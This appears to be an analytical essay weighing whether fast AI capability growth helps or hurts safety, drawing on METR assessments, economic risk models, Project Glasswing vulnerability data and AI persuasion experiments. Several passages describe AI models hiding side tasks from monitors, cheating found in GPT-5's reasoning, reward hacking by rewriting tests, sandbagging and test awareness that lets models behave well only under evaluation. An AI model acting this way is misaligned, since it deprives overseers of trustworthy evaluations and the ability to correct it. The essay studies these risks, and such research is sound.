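# Does Rapid AI Capability Growth Help or Hurt Safety? Manipulation, Correction and Their Relative Speeds

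## The question, the argument and its terms

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and people in the field have long disagreed about whether rapid progress helps or hurts. Developers release more capable systems every few months. Some think this pace is dangerous in itself, because each new system may deceive, manipulate or cheat in ways that nobody has yet learned to prevent. Others answer that more capable systems also help people find and repair such faults, so fast progress partly offsets the dangers it creates. Governments have to act before this dispute is settled. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave the public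 exposed.

One experiment shows how a single improvement can help both sides. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had one model monitor another that was acting as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. The monitor read the agent's actions and had to flag whether the agent was pursuing a side task in addition to its official one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company that trains a better model will probably use it both as an agent, where it would be better at hiding a side task, and as a monitor, where it would be better at spotting one.

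AI monitors already catch real misbehaviour. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR added that extending the method as models become more capable would take considerable work.

### The argument

The reasoning behind the dispute comes down to three premises.

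1. Faster growth in AI capability brings new and stronger forms of risky behaviour sooner.
2. The same growth speeds up the work that finds and corrects such behaviour.
3. Whether growth helps or hurts safety therefore depends on which of these speeds up more, and on whether people can survive the failures that happen before a correction arrives.

"Risky behaviour" here mostly means manipulative strategies and reward hacking. A manipulative strategy gets a result by deceiving people or overseers, or by exploiting their weaknesses. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without achieving the task's purpose. For example, a model asked to repair a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

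We can't tell whether to welcome growth just from knowing that it brings trouble sooner and speeds up repair. Suppose growth doubles the number of serious flaws that turn up each year. If developers also repair each flaw three times as fast, they have fewer flaws open at any moment than before. If they repair each one only 1.2 times as fast, they have more.

A count of open flaws also doesn't measure how serious they are. Repairing most flaws quickly helps a developer little if one failure makes further repair impossible. Such a failure can come from state risk or step risk. State risk grows the longer a dangerous condition lasts, such as a period when a company guards a powerful model so poorly that thieves could steal it. Step risk comes once, from a transition, such as the first time a company lets AI systems run its research without supervision. Moving quickly through a dangerous condition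 reduces the total state risk, but hurrying into a transition leaves less time to prepare for it.

### Level, growth rate and propensity

The capability level is how much the most capable systems can do at a given date. The growth rate is how fast that level rises, and acceleration is a rise in the growth rate. The argument above is about the growth rate. Testers would have years to study each system if very capable AI improved slowly, whereas much weaker AI could improve so fast that every study was out of date on publication.

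Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, had to separate these quantities when it asked whether progress had sped up. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, it found that progress on three measures was best described by two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the older models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, and other curves fit the individual measures about as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The difference between a jump and a faster rate matters because the people doing the correcting can catch up after a jump, but a faster rate gives them no pause in which to do so.

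Capability, which sets how much harm a system could do, also differs from propensity, which is how often it behaves badly when it could. A model that could talk almost anyone out of their savings but never tries is, for now, less of a problem than a mediocre one that tries every day. Growth raises capability by definition, but researchers have to test whether it also raises propensity.

A model can deliberately do badly on a test and so appear less capable than it is. METR considered that possibility with GPT-5 and judged it unlikely, partly because of the AI review. A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Researchers call this recognition test awareness, and it can make good behaviour in tests uninformative. Writing in METR's *Notes* on 16 November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe sending AI "investigator" agents through 19 tests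 of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a planted temptation. Testers can use an agent that spots fakes to build more convincing tests, but they learn less from testing a model that can spot them. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February 2026 that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release for this reason.

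### How a flaw gets corrected

Corrective feedback is any process in which people or AI systems find a failure, explain it, fix it and check the fix. It has five steps:

1. Detect: somebody notices that the system has failed.
2. Diagnose: somebody works out why.
3. Fix: developers change the model, its training or the safeguards around it.
4. Deploy: the change reaches the systems that people actually use.
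5. Verify: somebody checks that the failure has stopped, and has not merely moved out of sight.

AI may speed up some of these steps and not others, in which case the slowest step limits the overall speed. That step may not be the one that takes the most ingenuity. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses classifiers (filter programs) to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters already existed, so the repair presumably needed no new science. Most of the eleven-month delay probably occurred because nobody had noticed the problem. A more capable model would have shortened the delay only if someone had assigned it to look for such problems.

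Verification can fail if a model can recognise tests. Retraining may then teach the model to behave well in tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere, and a developer who checks the fix with the same kind of test will wrongly conclude that it worked.

Correction time is the time from a flaw's first appearance until a working fix is in use. Growth during correction is the rise in capability over that time, which equals the growth rate multiplied by the correction time. A flaw that was a nuisance when it appeared may be dangerous by the time it is fixed, because the systems that share it are by then much more capable.

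Three main channels expose failures and build pressure to fix them. In self-reflection, a system examines, reports on or revises its own outputs, reasoning or behaviour. In adversarial testing, people or AI systems deliberately try to make a system fail before others do. In reputational correction, a company changes its conduct after losing the trust of customers, staff, investors or governments. These channels are poor substitutes for one another. Customers can force a company to act by leaving, but they can't explain why its model lied. A tester may be able to explain that but lack the power to make the company act.

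### How fast capability is growing now

The most detailed outside evidence on the current rate covers one company and comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

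METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public figure behind this estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own figure, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

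Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An acceleration of 1.1 would be very small, so "twice as fast" depends partly on METR's judgement.

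METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

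Still, a twelvefold gain per person could be compatible with a twofold gain in progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats overall capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so their growth rates add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must more than double its growth rate to double the total growth rate, and she puts the necessary factor at roughly 2 to 3. Software improvements depend in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each, so labour alone must speed up by the square of the factor, which is 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out faster when everyone works faster, which raises her very uncertain estimate of the necessary labour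 speedup to about 10 times.

The AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Persuading someone or hiding a motive from an overseer is not such a task, so a doubled rate on the index does not show that AI is improving twice as fast at manipulation, or at the parts of safety work that depend on judgement. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is, and that further automation could push the true rate above its estimate.

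Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, has a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that the speed-up was real "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true, since the rate of progress doesn't measure how dangerous the models are. But when safeguards depend on a measurement, disputes about it delay them.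 Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, while the company's stock-market filing says only that it "may imminently meet" it.

The share of the speed-up that comes from AI matters because more capable AI could speed up AI research further. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. In its full form it involves no humans, and nobody has reported that yet. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. METR likewise heard that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

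But the partial form is enough to change the growth rate. METR (2026) objected in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. By November, METR saw no significant bottleneck to progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident of this. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* how this would limit correction, since each model would arrive sooner than the last and people would have less time to verify that it is safe before it helps build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the rate of capability growth without stopping development.

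Outsiders can check little of the assessment. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR's figures therefore describe how fast capability is growing at one company, but not how much of its computing power goes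 into correction.

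## How the speeds of growth and correction combine

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to. If so, the company has to correct each flaw in about half the time, or capability will rise further than before while the flaw remains. AI can do some of the correcting, but how much this helps depends on how much of the work still has to wait for people.

### A model of correction time

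A small model shows why. It is a made-up illustration, and its numbers come from no study.

Correction time has two parts. Some of the work moves at the pace of people and institutions: a reviewer finds time to read a report, a committee approves a change, customers install an update. Call the days this takes *h*. AI can speed up other work, such as searching records for the cause of a failure or writing new code. Call the days this takes at today's pace *m*, and the speed-up *s*, so that *s* = 2 means AI halves the time. If *g* is the growth rate of capability, then

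correction time = *h* + *m*/*s*

growth during correction = *g* × (*h* + *m*/*s*)

Suppose capability grows by 14 points a year on some index, *h* and *m* are 30 days each, and the speed-up *s* starts at 1. A flaw stays open for 60 days, and capability rises by 14 × 60/365 = 2.3 points in that time. If the growth rate and the speed-up both double, AI's part of the work takes 15 days instead of 30, so the flaw closes after 45 days. But capability rises by 28 × 45/365 = 3.45 points while it is open, 50% more than before.

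To hold the rise at 2.3 points, the developer would have to close the flaw in 30 days. The human part of the work alone takes 30 days, so the AI part would have to take no time. If AI could speed up the whole job (*h* = 0 and *m* = 60), doubling both rates would close the flaw in 30 days and keep the rise at 2.3 points.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer processors in 1967. Speeding up one part of a task can't save more time than that part takes. If AI can help with half of a job, making that half ten times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

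The speed-up a developer needs therefore depends heavily on the human share. In the table, the total always starts at 60 days and the growth rate doubles.

| Days at human pace | Days AI can speed up | Speed-up needed to hold the rise at 2.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 times |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 40 | 4 times |
| 25 | 35 | 7 times |
| 30 | 30 | no speed-up is enough |

A developer in the bottom row can still get out of it by changing how people work. If it cuts the human part from 30 days to 20, a threefold speed-up of the other 30 days would be enough.

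Whether the world with doubled rates is safer or more dangerous depends on whether the harm grows with time or with the model's capability. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine hurts people every day it is in use, so 45 days are better than 60. A flaw that leads models to hide side tasks from their overseers may do little damage in a weak model but a great deal in a strong one. For that flaw, the 3.45 points matter more than the 15 days saved.

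It also depends on whether people compare years or equal amounts of progress. Suppose every index point brings one new flaw. At the old rates, 14 flaws a year stay open for 60 days each, which makes 840 flaw-days a year. At the doubled rates, 28 flaws a year stay open for 45 days each, which makes 1,260 flaw-days, so each year is worse. But a climb of 14 points now takes half a year and produces 630 flaw-days instead of 840. The total for the climb should matter to someone who expects AI to become safe once it reaches some higher level, but there is no final total for someone who expects new flaws to keep coming indefinitely.

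The model favors correction in two ways. In the example, *s* rises as fast as *g*, although AI could speed up capability research more than safety research (the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the two as competing feedback loops). The model also assumes that work on every flaw can start immediately, without a queue.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which grow with the time we are exposed to them, from step risks, which come from making a particular advance. Building the first AI that outthinks people is a step risk, so taking twice as long to do it does not by itself double the danger.

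In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to a frontier AI company. A model in use creates state risk, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model creates step risk, because nobody yet knows its properties. If the company slows down, it makes the same gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but the models already in use still create state risk.

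On this accounting alone, slowing down could only do harm, but in Gan's model delay also gives researchers time to build up safety knowledge, which makes every later AI model less dangerous. Delay helps only if that knowledge adds enough protection to outweigh the added exposure. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research produces in a given time, so a regulator can't look up whether a delay would help.

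The correction-time model also allows for the possibility that faster growth raises step risk. A company that trains a new model before fixing the old one takes its next step with more flaws uncorrected, which could make the step itself more dangerous. Gan treats the step risk of a given advance as the same at any speed.

### The case that faster growth is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most developed argument for speed. It covers technology in general, with AI as one example, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

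They start with the hazard rate, which is the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so in Gan's example a hazard of 1% a month comes to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This probability is a little below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

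In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The risk at each level of technology is the hazard rate at that level multiplied by the time spent there. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time at every level and so halves the risk. The hazard rate climbs sooner than it would have, though no higher, so people who live through the acceleration may still think it a mistake.

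The area is finite only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough. If it never does, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed, so faster growth can't make one more likely. Stopping growth leaves people at the present hazard rate forever, which also makes a catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

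Technology has so far pushed the hazard rate up, but they argue that it can eventually fall because people buy more safety as they become richer. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up to reduce risk. When society is poor, an extra unit of consumption is worth a lot, so the planner accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. As society grows richer, that extra unit becomes worth much less, and survival becomes worth more because people have better lives to lose. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that grows with early industry and shrinks once people can afford to clean it up.

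The turn is not guaranteed to save anyone. It depends on a number that economists write as γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next dollar. With γ = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. In that case the hazard rate eventually falls each year by

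*g* × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. The hazard falls at a rate proportional to *g*, so it falls twice as fast in an economy that grows twice as fast.

With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in a simulation (2% growth, α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5), the formula gives a fall of only 0.4% a year. The simulation begins in 1949, and its hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Some of the values were chosen to make the graph clear, so the dates are not a forecast, but the example shows that a decade's head start can bring little benefit when the present hazard is low.

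Faster growth has another advantage in their model. A planner who expects a richer future has more to lose and therefore spends more on safety before the growth arrives.

### Where the argument depends on good policy

This reasoning assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together. One of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own examples shows how much depends on this assumption. In it, safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the rest of technology, and the hazard rate equals the technology level divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the hazard rate falls fast enough for survival to be possible. If technology speeds up and grows in proportion to time to the power of 1.5, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

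The calendar plays the same role there as *h* does in the correction-time model. Safety work that can't go faster falls behind when other work speeds up. This could easily happen in AI if the safety work that depends on judgement speeds up less than the well-specified tasks that METR measured.

People can also change what they speed up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a company that moves computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as having a speed but no direction. They would not object to this, since they say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

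The assumption of a planner is harder to defend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner may care little about the distant future, but still weighs the full harm of a catastrophe against the consumption given up for safety. Several companies compete to build AI, and none of them is in that position. A company that delays a product to make it safer pays for the whole delay, while everyone shares the benefit, and getting richer does not change that. It may also lose customers to competitors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from optimal, and that this can weaken or reverse their result. They conclude that slowing technology reduces risk only if there is "a policy failure severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the gain from growth, a condition that does not seem far-fetched for AI.

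In the simulation, wealth changes people's priorities over decades, whereas the pace of AI growth at Anthropic roughly doubled within about a year. Neither household wealth nor governments' ability to regulate grows much in that time. Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about the long run, several generations of AI models could arrive before the extra wealth improves safety.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to an earlier version of the model. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he objected that the model made consumption the source of existential risk, when the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying dangers. The 2024 version lets technology raise the hazard rate directly, which is presented as an answer to this criticism. That does correct the source of the danger, but the hazard rate still falls only because a richer planner gives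 up more consumption for safety, so the doubts about real planners remain.

### When development itself is the danger

So far the hazard rate has depended on the level of technology. If the danger comes from developing new technology, as with Bostrom's step risks, the hazard rate also depends on the growth rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and give it an exponent, ζ (zeta), which measures how sharply the hazard rate rises with the growth rate.

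If speed doubles and safety policy does not change, a given stretch of progress takes half as long, so the effect on total risk depends on how much the danger per year rises. If ζ = 1, the danger per year doubles and the total risk stays the same. If ζ = 2, the danger per year quadruples and the total doubles. If ζ = 0.5, the danger per year rises by only about 41%, and the total falls by about 29%. A commenter on an early draft, under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, described the case where ζ = 1: acceleration should squeeze the hazard curve sideways but also stretch it upwards, so that the area under it barely changes. The economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption when he compares new technologies to rounds of Russian roulette, where the danger of each round does not depend on how quickly the next one follows.

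The correction-time model suggests that ζ may be above 1 for AI. Suppose that the danger of each advance is proportional to growth during correction, since that is how far capability gets ahead of the fixes. In the worked example, doubling both rates made growth during correction 1.5 times as large. With twice as many advances a year, each 1.5 times as dangerous, the danger per year triples, so ζ is about 1.6. ζ would be 1 if AI could speed up all of the correction work, and 2 if it could speed up none of it. These figures are made up, like those in the example, but they show how slow human work could make an otherwise neutral speed-up harmful.

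Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a good planner has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values from their simulation. Before then, the limit is still 1. The limit is higher once safety spending has begun because the planner responds to faster and more dangerous progress by spending more on safety, which can outweigh the extra danger.

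They warn that their formula overstates this effect, because in it one safety measure can cover many dangerous projects at once. That assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can catch an outbreak from any number of laboratories, but wrong for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. AI has both kinds of safety measure. An automatic monitor can watch thousands of conversations at the same time, but a researcher who spends a month investigating one model can't spend that month on another.

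If all the danger comes from development, stopping completely is the safest course, because nobody takes the later, more dangerous steps. The case for continuing requires some state risk as well. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk and conclude that it "is typically positive and may easily be high". A passage from this version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that if the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of development, faster growth raises transition risk, and the safest rate can be finite. It stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

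The safest rate of capability growth may be above zero but still well below the present rate, so it doesn't follow from the paper that slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely, which is how 2PM, a business newsletter, reads it. To take invented numbers, suppose state risk is 0.5% a year at any speed. Suppose transition risk is also 0.5% a year when capability grows by 10 points a year, and quadruples whenever growth doubles. At 10 points a year, each point gained then carries a total risk of 0.1%. At either 5 or 20 points a year, the risk per point is higher, at 0.125%. If state risk were only a quarter as large, the safest pace would be 5 points a year.

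The disagreement over speed therefore depends largely on how dangerous it is to stay at the current level of capability. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it, so he was wary of faster progress in computer hardware. That judgement favours a slow approach, but it was about a world without capable AI systems. Now that companies have deployed such systems with known and unknown flaws, standing still is more dangerous than it was in 2014, though nobody knows how much more.

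### A check against software flaws

Software security has data on what happens when AI speeds up one step of correction much more than the others. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit, and a patch is the code that fixes it. Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. Volunteers maintain many of these projects.

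In April 2026 Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations began using its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software, an effort called Project Glasswing. By 22 May they had found more than ten thousand they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also ran the model on over 1,000 open-source projects and reported what it found to their maintainers.

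The patches came much more slowly. A post on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) preserves the totals from Anthropic's public dashboard for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
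| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In just over five months, the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with a patch doubled. Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day, and maintainers patched about 3. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

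In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few of the reported flaws. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy allows before it publishes the details. It was probably missing some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. It was also adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". By November, the 90 days had passed for all of those reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported before 22 May, 967 of those early reports still had no known patch after 164 days. Some of the 967 may not need one, since Anthropic has withdrawn some findings and maintainers may decide that others are harmless. But the backlog is too large to be explained entirely by delays in recording patches.

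People were the bottleneck at several points. Claude had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, so that figure is not a count of real flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them. Anthropic calls this human checking "the rate limiting step" and says that it holds many confirmed bugs it has not yet had the capacity to report. It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, which left more of the checking to them.

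Maintainers then had to find time to write the patches. Several told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. That average presumably leaves out bugs still waiting for a patch, so it describes how long a patch takes when someone gets round to it, and many flaws wait far longer than the work itself takes.

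False alarms make the wait worse. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings would give maintainers little help in deciding what to fix first, because so many reports would look urgent.

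The simple model is too optimistic because it treats *h* as a fixed number of days. A maintainer who receives ten times as many reports takes longer to reach each one, so faster detection lengthens the human part of correction when it produces more reports. The wait keeps growing for as long as reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them.

The size of the problem is uncertain because nearly all the figures come from Anthropic. When Garrity checked them about five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 patched findings but the detailed ledger showed only 202. The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already called something about the May data "fishy" and objected that the company was withholding the details. Public records can't settle the matter either. Epoch AI tracks vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations, but cautions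 that its figures omit those found but not disclosed. Still, Anthropic, Garrity and Schneier agree that the project found far more vulnerabilities than anyone fixed, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate that gap.

Companies that own their code did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also sells a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, businesses used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. The flaws were different and many businesses shared the work, so this rate can't be compared directly with the 3 a day in open-source projects. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies fixing their own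 code, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Much of *h* therefore depends on who has the authority and staff to make a change, and money can shorten it. Anthropic has since said it will gradually move its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches deployed.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic does not count installations. Meanwhile, attackers' tools improve. In May the company expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, which would make it much cheaper to find and exploit the same flaws. By the time a volunteer fixes a vulnerability that only one closely held model could find in the spring, ordinary criminals may be able to find it too. The harm here depends much more on how capable models become during correction than on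 how many days correction takes.

Flaws in AI models themselves resemble the Firefox case in that the developer owns the model and can retrain it without asking a volunteer. But confirming a fix is harder than for anything in Glasswing. An engineer can usually reproduce a software bug, change the code and watch the crash disappear. There is no equivalent check for a model that deceives its overseers only occasionally, and perhaps never when it recognises a test, so more of the work falls to people who have to judge whether the fix was real.

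## What faster growth does to manipulation, deception and cheating

Slow correction does more damage if uncorrected flaws get worse as models improve. A more capable model may be better at manipulating people or cheating, may do these things more often, or may do more harm each time. Researchers know much more about the first possibility than about the other two.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI models with human persuaders. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to raise the rating, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political,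 so that the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A second group was made up of the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers in a later experiment had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

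| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

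The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. Giving someone accurate facts is not manipulation, but an AI that invented its facts would apparently have been almost as persuasive.

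AI has become more persuasive over time. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that systems pitted against professional debaters could not match them. But persuasion may not improve at the same rate as general capability. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), found that a model's size mattered less than its prompt and its post-training (the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text). A developer could therefore choose whether to make a model much more persuasive without making it much better at anything else.

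These experiments measure how well models can persuade, but they provide almost no evidence of how inclined models are to manipulate people unprompted, because the researchers instructed them to persuade. For now, the intentions of the people giving the instructions probably matter more. A fraudster used to need a skilled person for every conversation, and AI removes that limit.

The harm from a single conversation may be small. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. But an AI can repeat the conversation at little cost, and nobody has yet tested whether repetition sustains the effect.

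People may also learn to resist AI persuasion, as they learned to ignore banner advertisements, but there is little evidence so far that they do. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated, the obvious way to put people on guard, makes it less persuasive. The fading of the effect is not evidence that people are adapting either, since people forget arguments from any source.

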